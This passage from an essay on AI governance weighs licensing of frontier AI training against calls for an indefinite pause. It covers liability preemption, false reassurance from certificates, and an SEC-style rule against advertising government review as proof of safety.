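Unlike the earlier objectors, people who want frontier development to stop worry that a supervisor would restrict developers too little. In a 2023 essay for Time, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, without exceptions for governments. On that view, a license for such a run is permission to endanger everyone. The agency's approval might also reassure the public and make a ban seem less urgent. Lyons, who opposes both licensing and a halt, likewise thinks that a certificate could provide a "false sense of security."

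Official approval can protect a company from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a medical device blocks many lawsuits by injured patients. An AI developer with a federal certificate would surely ask for similar treatment. It might also advertise that the government had checked its model, without explaining how little the check could prove.

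But a halt would require much of the same oversight. The government would need to know which companies were training large models, where their computers were and whether they had stopped. Even the Sanders–Casar ban depends on a new department to enforce it. A country that started with registration and inspections could impose a pause sooner than one with neither. If the supervisor's staff found dangers that the companies had hidden, its reports might also persuade people that a pause was necessary.

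Congress could limit the false reassurance by borrowing a rule from securities law. A company that registers shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission may not tell buyers that the commission has approved them as an investment. An AI law could forbid developers to advertise a completed review as proof of safety, and it could preserve injured people's right to sue. Congress could also require the supervisor to report to it each year on whether any line of development should stop. None of this would satisfy someone who thinks the next training run could be fatal, because a supervisor with limited powers would still let it go ahead.
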